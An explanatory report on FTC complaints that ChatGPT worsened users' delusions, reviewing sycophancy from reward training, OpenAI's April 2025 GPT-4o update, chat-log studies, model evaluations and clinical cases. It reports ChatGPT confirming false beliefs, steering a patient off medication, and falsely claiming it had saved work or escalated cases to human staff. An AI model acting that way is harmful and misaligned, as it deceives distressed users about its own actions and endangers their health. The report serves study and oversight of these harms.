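# Wired's October 2025 review of FTC complaints about ChatGPT and delusions

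## The complaints and what they can prove

In October 2025 the magazine Wired reported on roughly 200 complaints about OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. People had sent them to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces federal law against unfair or deceptive business practices. In at least seven, the complainants alleged severe psychological harm, saying that ChatGPT had triggered or worsened delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises. The press had covered individual cases like these in 2024 and 2025. The complaints seemed to offer firmer evidence because they were part of a government record, which raises the question of how much that record can prove.

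This section takes Wired's findings from other outlets' accounts. The period, November 2022 to August 2025, comes from the blog post *AI chatbots trigger psychological risks*. The count of seven comes from *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI. Some retellings conflate those seven complaints with the 200 that mention ChatGPT at all. The blog post's headline, for example, refers to 200 complaints "of emotional manipulation and spiritual crises".

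Cases like the seven are usually called "AI psychosis", a popular label, not a diagnosis, for delusions or related crises that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. A delusion is a fixed belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence, according to the psychiatric definition quoted in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). Psychosis is broader and can include hallucinations and disorganized speech, whereas the reported chatbot cases mostly involve delusions, as *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that the label groups conditions that clinicians usually separate and can make fairly mundane beliefs look like illness. The variant "AI-induced psychosis" also implies that AI was the cause. These distinctions matter for the FTC complaints because none of the published ones comes with a diagnosis.

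### From complaint to public record

The FTC keeps complaints in Consumer Sentinel, a database it shares with law enforcement and uses to choose what to investigate. Some complaints come directly from the public. Others come through nearly 180 outside sources, including government agencies and industry members, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Sentinel received 6.5 million reports in 2024. The FTC warns in its *2024 Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book* (2025) that the reports are unverified and do not come from a survey.

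The FTC does not reply to every complaint. Juliana Henderson, an FTC spokesperson, said in FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* that the agency uses complaints to "help target our investigatory resources" and to tell consumers about fraud trends. She did not say whether it was using them to investigate any particular AI service. A complaint is therefore closer to a tip than to a case, and nobody has to verify it before it enters the database.

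ChatGPT accounts for a very small share of the complaints the FTC receives. Two hundred complaints over 34 months is about six a month, while the FTC's *Top 50 Companies Receiving Consumer Sentinel Network Complaints* (2025) lists 7,128 for Amazon in August 2025 alone. Some of those may be about fraudsters posing as Amazon, since the category beside the figure is "Business Imposters". An agency that ranked its priorities by complaint counts would probably never reach the seven complaints.

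Journalists obtained the complaints through requests under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The FTC removes names and other identifying details before releasing complaints. This protects the complainants, some of whom were plainly in distress when they wrote, but it also prevents reporters from contacting them.

### What the complainants wrote

The most useful set of texts appeared in Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. The editors announced seven complaints but printed eight, most with a state, a month and an age band. Their value as evidence varies widely and depends a good deal on whether the writer is a relative who observed the user, a user looking back on the episode, or a user who still holds the belief or offers the chatbot's output as proof of it.

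Only one complaint comes from a relative. In March 2025 a mother in Utah reported that her son was having a "delusional breakdown" while using ChatGPT, and that it was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She wanted help stopping the advice and hadn't been able to find a phone number for OpenAI. Her account is useful because a person in the middle of a breakdown is badly placed to report it. But the text is in the third person ("The consumer is reporting on behalf of her son"), so someone else probably wrote down what she said, and ChatGPT's words passed through two or three people before reaching the reader. The son also already had a prescription, for an unnamed condition. His mother said that ChatGPT was "exacerbating" his delusions, which is a weaker claim than saying that it caused them.

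A Florida user in their thirties wrote in June 2025, after the episode was over, that through long use ChatGPT had simulated emotional intimacy, "spiritual mentorship" and something like therapy, and had drawn them into a symbolic story that felt real. Much of the distress began when the user realized that the experience was synthetic, which left them doubting their own perception and identity. The user asked the FTC to push for clear warnings about psychological risk, ethical limits on emotionally immersive AI, and enforcement. They had also written a formal demand letter and set out a legal theory of negligent infliction of emotional distress. The text is not enough to establish whether this was ever a delusion in the strict sense. It is doubtful, because the belief eventually yielded to the facts, though delusions do sometimes lift.

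The Virginia complaint, from April 2025, is more alarming. A user in their early sixties had spent several weeks with ChatGPT on what they took to be a real spiritual and legal crisis involving people they knew. The chatbot produced vivid accounts of murder investigations, surveillance and assassination threats. When the user asked whether these were real, it said yes or replied in poetic language that sounded like a yes. The user came to believe that killers were hunting them and that the people closest to them had betrayed them. When the user wrote the complaint, they had not slept for more than 24 hours. They asked for an investigation of the chat logs, contact from a human at OpenAI, a written acknowledgment of harm, and compensation, including for preparing to start a business based on a system that did not exist.

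This user was also looking back, but after hours rather than months, and still sounds afraid while calling the perceptions false. The complaint cannot show who first brought up the murder plot. If ChatGPT elaborated on a suspicion the user already had, that is a serious failure, but a different one from inventing the plot unprompted. A transcript would probably show which happened.

The Pennsylvania complaint doesn't involve a delusion, but it may be the best of the eight for a consumer protection agency. Its writer was a paying subscriber in their thirties with chronic illness and dangerously high blood pressure, who spent 3 to 5 April 2025 writing with ChatGPT to work through trauma. When the user asked ChatGPT to compile and save the work, it replied that it had saved everything, had escalated the matter to human support, was contacting the staff every hour, and that the user could rest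 because help was coming. None of this was true, and the user received mostly blank documents, fragments and rewritten versions. They reported that their blood pressure had spiked while they waited. They asked the FTC to investigate the false assurances, the protection of the brand over its users, and the system's tendency to deceive people in distress.

Here a product made specific false statements about what the service was doing, and a paying customer relied on them. Someone with access to OpenAI's records could check that without diagnosing the complainant. The raw complaint file that FedScoop published has a longer example. According to the complaint, from May to August 2025 ChatGPT repeatedly generated false claims that internal hiring teams were reviewing a user for jobs at technology companies, and it produced two fake offer letters, for $96,500 and $122,000. The user was apparently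 wrong about the job for three months, which is hard to call an illness when the letters looked official.

The North Carolina complaint is different because the writer still believed what they were reporting. In July 2025 this user, in their thirties, wrote that over about 18 days they had developed more than 240 "intellectual property structures", and that the company had stolen and sold them all. They said it had also stolen their "soulprint", meaning how they type and think, to update ChatGPT. They asked for injunctions, the recovery of money and intellectual property, and public exposure if necessary. They ended by pleading for help and saying they felt "very alone". The complaint is weak as an allegation of theft, although the underlying worry, that a company trains its models on what users type, is ordinary. It is better evidence of the state the user was in, but it doesn't establish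 when that state began, and it offers only the user's word that ChatGPT contributed to it.

A user in Washington State, also in their thirties, gave the most exact details. On 11 April 2025, over 57 minutes and 71 exchanges, the user repeatedly asked ChatGPT to confirm that they were in touch with reality. ChatGPT told them that they were not hallucinating and that its earlier statements were real and validated. Later in the session, it said that those affirmations might have been hallucinations and that it could not validate anything because it had no persistent memory. The user reported derealization (a sense that the world is unreal) and distrust of their own thinking. The complaint lists possible legal violations but makes no specific request. Its closing lines describe it as "admissible testimony from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT wrote part of it.

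Complainants often cite the chatbot's own output as evidence. A user in Louisiana wrote that ChatGPT had deliberately induced weeks of delusion to extract information, and claimed to have "hard provable records". An independent researcher reported that ChatGPT had admitted to being dangerous and programmed to deceive. In the file from FedScoop, one user with nearly 5,000 screenshots described an undisclosed psychological experiment to which "the AI itself ultimately confessed". Another claimed losses of more than $173,000 in penalties that ChatGPT had supposedly acknowledged owing. A third had three versions of the model "independently" confirm that OpenAI had stolen their ideas.

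Such confessions prove very little about OpenAI. A chatbot has no access to the company's internal decisions, and because of sycophancy, its tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, someone who presses for an admission may well get one. Part of the Pennsylvania complaint has the same flaw, since it cites ChatGPT's own explanation that it puts the brand first as evidence of the company's motive. The screenshots could still matter because, if they are genuine, they show a product reinforcing a user's suspicion of being watched or robbed.

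### Three releases from one database

| Release | Complaints | Companies covered | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wired | About 200, at least seven alleging severe psychological harm | OpenAI (complaints mentioning ChatGPT) | November 2022 to August 2025 |
| Gizmodo | 93, of which eight appeared in print | OpenAI (complaints about ChatGPT) | One year |
| FedScoop | About 200, published as a raw file | Several, including xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic | Mostly 2025 |

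Adding these up to nearly 500 would be a mistake because the sets appear to overlap. Phrases and details from at least four of the eight complaints in Gizmodo recur in coverage of Wired's report: the son told to stop his medication, the user "spiritually marked" in a divine war, the user asking whether they were hallucinating, and the plea from someone who felt very alone. The two sets are not identical, though. Analytics Insight's *ChatGPT Users Report Emotional Distress, OpenAI Introduces Safety Measures* quotes a complainant on the chatbot's "highly convincing emotional language", and that complaint is not among Gizmodo's eight. Most of the OpenAI entries in the release to FedScoop date from the summer of 2025, inside Wired's period, so many of them should be in Wired's 200 as well.

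The two totals of 200 count different things and match only by coincidence. A large share of the xAI entries in the FedScoop file concern fake cryptocurrency tokens that fraudsters sold under the company's name. The file also contains follow-ups and several near-verbatim duplicates, so some entries concern the same person or event. Some of the psychological complaints in the file are about other chatbots. One person, writing under the Anthropic heading, described four months of manipulation across several AI platforms and an emotional breakdown in front of their young children. A DeepSeek user described invented payouts and death threats. Wired's review covered complaints that mention ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT is worse than its rivals.

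Some complainants wanted the opposite of what the Florida user wanted. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which had been the default ChatGPT model that spring, and moved users to GPT-5. Paying users got the old model back within days. One free user, who had been relying on GPT-4o during rehabilitation under a psychologist's guidance, reported shaking uncontrollably and being able to eat only soup. They wrote that their psychiatrist had seen them improving with the model's help and had to adjust their medication after it disappeared. FedScoop ran two passages from this complaint as separate excerpts, which readers could easily mistake for the accounts of two people.

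At least five complaints about the withdrawal follow one template, with the same headings and similar demands for an investigation, at least 30 days' notice before a model's removal and a 12-month transition. One filer left the placeholder "(Country)" unfilled, and another dated their use of ChatGPT from 29 February 2025, a date that does not exist. So this was a coordinated campaign, at least in part, and the five filings should not count as five independent observations. The filers' distress may still be real. A regulator would find it hard to satisfy both them and the Florida user, because much of what these users wanted back is the emotional responsiveness that the Florida user wanted limited. A subscriber to the $200-a-month plan similarly complained that "mechanical hotline scripts" had worsened their distress.

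### How far the records go

Neither newsroom could verify the complaints, and FedScoop warned that the companies might not have caused the problems. Several complainants offered transcripts or screenshots, but the published records contain no chat logs, only the complainants' summaries, which leave out the user's half of the conversation.

The complaints also lack medical history, apart from a few details such as the Utah son's prescription. A later survey, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), analyzes 185 accounts of mental health harm linked to chatbots, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Previous mental illness appeared in 32.4% of the accounts and previous psychosis in 5.9%. The researchers judged delusions to be present in 102 accounts, so a little under half of these reports of harm did not clearly involve delusions. The respondents chose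 to come forward, and the percentages cannot be applied to the FTC's complainants. The FTC complaints do not contain enough information to sort them even roughly in these ways.

People choose whether to complain to the FTC, so the complaints could understate or overstate how common harm is. An FTC official told The Spokesman-Review that not everyone who loses money to a scam reports it, and people whose delusions involve a chatbot have another reason not to, because they see nothing to complain about while they trust it. But someone who feels persecuted may be unusually ready to write to a federal agency. The records don't show which effect is larger. Seven complaints out of 200 therefore can't be used to calculate a rate of harm among ChatGPT's users, who numbered about 700 million a week by OpenAI's count when Gizmodo published.

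The records show that by March 2025 the FTC had a report of ChatGPT worsening a delusion and steering a patient away from his medication, and that more reports of psychological harm followed within weeks. Two users in different states also made similar, specific allegations in the same month. The Virginia user wrote that they had asked ChatGPT directly whether its stories of murder and assassination were real, and that it had confirmed them or seemed to. The Washington user wrote that ChatGPT had confirmed their grip on reality when asked, then taken the confirmation back. These allegations fall short of proof, but they are stronger evidence than general claims of manipulation, and they are consistent with the survey, where the chatbot had validated the false belief in 50 of the 102 accounts with delusions.

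Another pattern, difficulty reaching a person at OpenAI, can be identified without a psychiatric assessment. The Utah mother could not find a number to call, the Virginia user asked for a person to get in touch, and the Pennsylvania user waited for support staff whom nobody had contacted. Complaints about unreachable or automated support appear throughout the OpenAI entries in the FedScoop file, many of them from people with no problem more serious than billing.

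The best complaints also include details that could help locate the conversations. The Washington user gave a date, a duration and a count of exchanges, and the Pennsylvania user named the three days on which ChatGPT promised help. If OpenAI still has those conversations, an investigator with the power to demand them could check both accounts and read the users' own messages, which the complaints leave out.

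## How an agreeable chatbot can strengthen a delusion

Most chatbots run on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Researchers trace much of chatbots' sycophancy, or tendency to flatter users, to a later stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings help shape how the model answers.

### How ratings teach a model to agree

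OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training cycle in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score each one for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. If raters give an answer a higher score because it matches what they already think, training pushes the model toward agreement, even if nobody asks for flattery.

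Raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not the answers are accurate, according to research cited in *An Echo Chamber of One*. Users often reward agreement too, and they engage more with agreeable bots, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). *An Echo Chamber of One* also reports that in SycEval, a test that uses mathematics and medical questions, models gave up a correct answer to match a user's mistake 14.66% of the time. Agreeing is probably easier still when there is no established right answer to check against, as with a suspicion that the neighbors are spies.

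Long conversations add a feedback loop, because a model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Suppose a user writes that a parked car means surveillance. A sycophantic reply offers a reason for the suspicion. The user treats that reason as a second opinion and writes the next message with more confidence. The user's and the model's messages now both support the suspicion, so the next reply will tend to build on it. A social media feed can also reinforce a suspicion, but it doesn't write new material in response to each thing the user says.

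*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes this argument mathematically. Its chatbot supplies examples that would be likely if the user's hypothesis were true, instead of examples drawn from the world as it is. For example, a user might start out giving a suspicion a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, and then get three replies that each look twice as likely if the suspicion is true. By Bayes' rule, the odds double three times, to 8 to 4, and the probability rises to about 67%. But the chatbot would have written the same replies if the suspicion were false, so they aren't evidence for it, and the user should have stayed at 20%. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* uses a formal model to show that even an ideal reasoner can end up in a delusional spiral. This shows that the loop can start without illness, but not that patients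 reason this way.

The first of these papers also tested the idea by asking people to find a hidden rule about numbers. Sycophantic replies and ordinary GPT replies both made participants less likely to find the rule and more confident in their guesses. Among the 105 people who got the ordinary replies, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first round and the third, a small effect (0.24 standard deviations). A number puzzle is also very different from a belief in assassins. Still, this is direct evidence that a chatbot's answers can raise people's confidence without bringing them closer to the truth, even when nobody has told the chatbot to flatter.

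### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback and called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a second account, published on 2 May, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also been validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

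Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no pre-release test tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

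The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured whether users liked the replies, and the update had trained the model partly to produce replies they liked. A more flattering model could be expected to do well on the test.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat bad behavior as a reason to block a launch. Outsiders can't check this account of the training, though OpenAI has little reason to invent a failure.

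The update was fully live for only about four days. Most of the episodes in the published complaints fall outside them.

| 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| March | Utah mother reports her son's breakdown |
| 3–5 April | ChatGPT makes false promises to the Pennsylvania user |
| 11 April | Washington user's 57-minute session |
| April, day unknown | Virginia user complains after several weeks of use |
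| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the GPT-4o update |
| 28–29 April | OpenAI withdraws it |
| May to August | ChatGPT produces fake job offers |
| June | Florida user complains after long use |
| July | North Carolina user complains about the previous 18 days or so |

The update cannot explain the Utah, Pennsylvania or Washington complaints, which came before it. The Virginia episode must also have begun before it, and the fake job offers and the North Carolina episode came after OpenAI restored the older version. The Florida user may have used the updated version, but only for a few days of a long period of use. So if ChatGPT contributed to the problem in most of these complaints, the fault lay in the ordinary product. The April update is still useful evidence about the mechanism, because OpenAI itself linked a change in the reward signals to a change in how the model responded to users' doubts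 and anger.

### Chat logs and tests of models

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines this loop in 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Most of the messages were exchanged with GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 37.5% ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

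These figures fit the idea that the user's belief shapes the chatbot's reply. It is harder to tell from the logs whether the reply then strengthens the belief. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message, but a user who was already absorbed would both send such messages and keep talking. The researchers also left out logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so it is unclear whether 70% is unusual.

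Many of the same researchers then used these logs to test newer models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 stretches of conversation, most about 20 messages long, from 18 harmed users. Each model was given the real transcript up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply, which another model scored for 16 behaviors. Behaviors in the "delusional" category, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming sentience, appeared in 86.2% of the original replies, but in 50.3% when GPT-4o answered the same messages again. The researchers had picked these stretches because they went badly, so some of that drop would happen with any rerun, and 50.3% is the fairer baseline for newer models.

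GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%, a large improvement. Progress has not been steady, since the older GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.3%, better than the later GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%, and one version of Grok 4.20 scored about 70%. Romantic or relationship-affirming replies were about twice as common in the large Claude Opus 4.7 (27.0%) as in the small Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.6%). Extra reasoning before answering made little difference. One Qwen model's reasoning often excused a harmful reply as role-play or metaphor.

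Moore and colleagues also varied the length of the conversation history. With 350 earlier messages added, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. For GPT-5.4, each additional 100 messages was associated with about four points more delusional behavior, even after the researchers accounted for how much of that behavior the history already contained. Length did not clearly affect sycophancy. A model that looks safe after 20 messages may therefore do worse in the conversations that worry clinicians, which can run to hundreds of messages. The scores depend on a scoring method that matched the human majority in 77.9% of checks in the earlier study. OpenAI and Google supported the work.

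The test never adds a model's new reply to the conversation, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4 would have let a user get that far in the first place. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this by keeping each model's replies in its conversation. In late 2025, the researchers sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day, from an invented user who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep and drifts from odd experiences into psychosis. Four psychology students rated when each model began to treat the situation as a clinical problem, and the researchers recorded when it first advised the user to step away from the chatbot.

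| Model | First clinical framing | First advice to step away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Never |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Never |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Day 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 and both Gemini 2.5 models | Never | Never |

Sterna and colleagues thought Haiku 4.5 intervened too early, because on day 3 the user had reported only mild oddities, and a person who gets a psychiatric referral for a strange coincidence may simply switch to another chatbot. The GPT-5.1 models recognized the crisis but kept offering to help the user themselves. The four models in the bottom row became more emotionally supportive as the user got worse and never named the problem. However, each model was tested in only one conversation, and the scripted user couldn't react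 to its advice.

Simpler tests suggest the same. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* summarizes a study in which all three versions of ChatGPT often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers, though GPT-5 did better than the free product. In the simulated conversations of *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), models that confirmed delusions more also tended to enable more harm (rank correlation 0.77). But simulated users cannot become deluded, so *AI Psychosis* (2026), which builds its users from old Reddit posts, warns that its scores track delusion-related language, not belief.

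### What clinicians have seen

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed case, that of a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work and had never had psychosis or mania. After a 36-hour "sleep deficit" on call, she started using GPT-4o and asked it, among other things, whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him. She kept pressing through another sleepless night, and it produced a list of his "digital footprints" and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

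Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother. Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She relapsed three months after the first episode, when she was again short of sleep. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement.

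Pierre and colleagues could read the patient's chat logs, which the FTC complaints lack. The logs show the chatbot moving from a warning to encouragement, but they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The patient had also lost sleep, was taking a stimulant and described a long-standing tendency to magical thinking.

Other published cases have similar complications. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice during a mania that the paper attributes to substance use. The 41-year-old in *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) had a history of psychosis linked to steroids and cannabis. The 19-year-old in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) had already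 been diagnosed with first-episode psychosis when he began spending most evenings with an AI. The chatbot may have hindered his recovery, but it can hardly have started the illness.

Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center found psychosis linked to chatbot use in 28 of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, or about one in 7,700, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of the 28 cases and had rarely set off new ones. The team searched the records for terms such as "ChatGPT", and three raters then read the notes, according to their preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. The count is probably too low because it includes only patients whose clinicians mentioned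 the chatbot in their notes.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers connect this timing with that model's sycophancy. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because chatbot use was also growing over those years and clinicians were becoming more likely to ask about it.

A team at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders, according to the university's own account, *New research*. The Danish rate looks higher than Vanderbilt's, but it covers more kinds of harm. Some patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, thinks it found only "the tip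 of the iceberg" but acknowledges that it doesn't prove that chatbots caused the harm.

### Cause or existing vulnerability

Those who doubt that chatbots cause psychosis can point out that delusions have long involved the technology of their time. A 1919 psychiatric paper described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them through invisible wires. People in the early stages of psychosis often sleep badly and withdraw from others, so they may well turn to a chatbot at night. In that case, the illness would be causing the chatbot use. The relapse on GPT-5 and the high share of Vanderbilt cases in which the symptoms came first both fit this explanation. The psychiatrist John Torous told Harvard (2026) that what emergency departments and clinics are seeing "seems very different" from the press accounts.

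The best argument on the other side is that a chatbot replies, so it can develop a delusion with the user, while a television can only feature in one. Pierre and colleagues concluded from the logs that the chatbot had played a facilitating or mediating role in forming their patient's beliefs. The Vanderbilt data offer some support. The researchers compared the 28 patients with another 28 who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. Seventeen of the chatbot users were in their first psychotic episode, compared with eight in the other group. If chatbots merely supplied a topic for delusions, the two groups should look more alike.

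That difference has another possible explanation. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people whose psychosis is just beginning are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. They may turn to chatbots for that reason, which would produce many first-episode cases even if chatbots had never caused one.

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. On that view, a chatbot could be one cause of a vulnerable person's episode, as lost sleep can be, if the episode would not have happened without it. No study has yet shown this for any group of patients. *The Parallel Consultation* holds that the evidence cannot establish even that chatbots make psychosis worse. This is right about what has been proved,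 but it seems too cautious about what is likely. Chat logs, model tests and clinical notes have different weaknesses, and all of them are consistent with chatbots strengthening existing delusions. The evidence that chatbots start psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well is much weaker.

Better evidence would need to date the conversations against the patient's medical history. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes a study that UCSF and Stanford plan to run comparing patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records. For some patients, the study might show whether the first symptoms came before or after the chatbot began to agree with them.

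## OpenAI's responses and its own figures

OpenAI spokesperson Kate Waters responded to the October 2025 coverage in a statement to TechCrunch. She pointed to a new default GPT-5 model, released early that month to detect signs of mania, delusion and psychosis and "de-escalate conversations in a supportive, grounding way", as quoted in All Global News' *ChatGPT Psychological Harm Reports to FTC*. OpenAI had also expanded access to hotlines, begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models, and added break reminders and parental controls. The company did not answer Gizmodo and declined to comment to FedScoop. Most of the measures Waters listed were in place or under way before Wired published, so they seem to be a response to problems that summer rather than to the complaints.

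### From break reminders to a new model

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It introduced break reminders the same day. During a long session, a pop-up asks whether this is a good time for a break, and one of its two buttons reads "Keep chatting". OpenAI did not disclose how long a session has to be, or whether the reminders get anyone to stop. Safety researchers have said that the idea came from a study published that March, in which the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average, and that it then made no progress for months. A reminder might help someone who has lost track of time, but someone in the Virginia user's state, sleepless and convinced that killers were coming, would probably click past it.

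OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It trains the model to respond to talk of self-harm with empathy and to suggest a hotline, such as 988 in the United States. Separate programs called classifiers check the model's replies and block those that break the rules. If a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, human reviewers can ban the account or alert the police. In the post, OpenAI conceded that classifiers sometimes underrated how serious a reply was and that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", but did not say how often either happened.

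OpenAI also admitted in that post that its first safeguards focused on acute self-harm and could miss other kinds of crisis, which bears more directly on the FTC complaints. It gave the example of a user who, after two nights without sleep, says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as playful and encourage it by asking curious questions. OpenAI promised an update that would have ChatGPT explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest.

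OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) explained the rerouting. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI planned to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked, because reasoning models had followed safety rules more consistently in its tests. The post also announced parental controls, including alerts when the system detects a teenager in acute distress. These controls could not have helped the adults who wrote most of the complaints Gizmodo printed.

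The update that Waters cited came out on 3 October. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5 Instant, the fast default model, now handled distress as well as the reasoning model, so the router would send conversations showing distress to Instant. This reversed a policy about a month old. The change may have been reasonable, since Moore and colleagues later found that extra reasoning made little difference to delusion-linked replies. But outsiders could not judge it at the time, because OpenAI did not publish what triggers the switch or how often it misses a user in distress. ChatGPT tells users which model is answering if they ask.

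On 27 October OpenAI also extended the self-harm section of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, to cover delusions and mania. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published the same day, includes a sample conversation with a user who believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model answers that no aircraft can do that, offers steps for calming down and suggests talking to a professional or a friend. This is far better than what the Virginia user described. But the reply also says "Let's keep talking" and ends with a question, which keeps a frightened person in the chat. Sterna and colleagues found the same pattern in the GPT-5.1 models, which recognized the invented user's crisis but never advised stepping away.

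None of these posts deals with false promises about the service itself, which were the core of the Pennsylvania complaint. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes a similar case, based on more than a million words of transcripts from Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had persuaded over nearly a month that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks wanted to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for internal review, and it insisted when he doubted it. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found that the company's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. So OpenAI had software that could spot at least some of this behavior before the October update, though it is unclear whether anyone was running it on conversations like his.

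### The weekly estimates

OpenAI's 27 October post, published days after Wired's report, also estimated the percentage of users who show signs of a crisis, but didn't give the number of people. Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The Decoder used that figure to calculate how many people the percentages represent.

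| What the conversations show | Share of weekly users | People per week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, because one person can show more than one kind of sign, so they should not be added together.

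To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what a worrying conversation looks like and estimated how often such conversations turned up in real traffic. This is difficult because they are rare. OpenAI's footnote compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Suppose a test for that disease is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among a million people, it will catch 99 of the 100 who are sick but also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. About 99% of the positive results will be wrong.

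The 0.07% estimate, or seven users in 10,000, is sensitive to small errors for the same reason. If the system wrongly flagged five users in every 10,000, only two of the seven would be real cases. Any cases it missed would make the true number higher. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, but it published neither its false-positive rate nor its miss rate, and it warned that the estimates might change materially.

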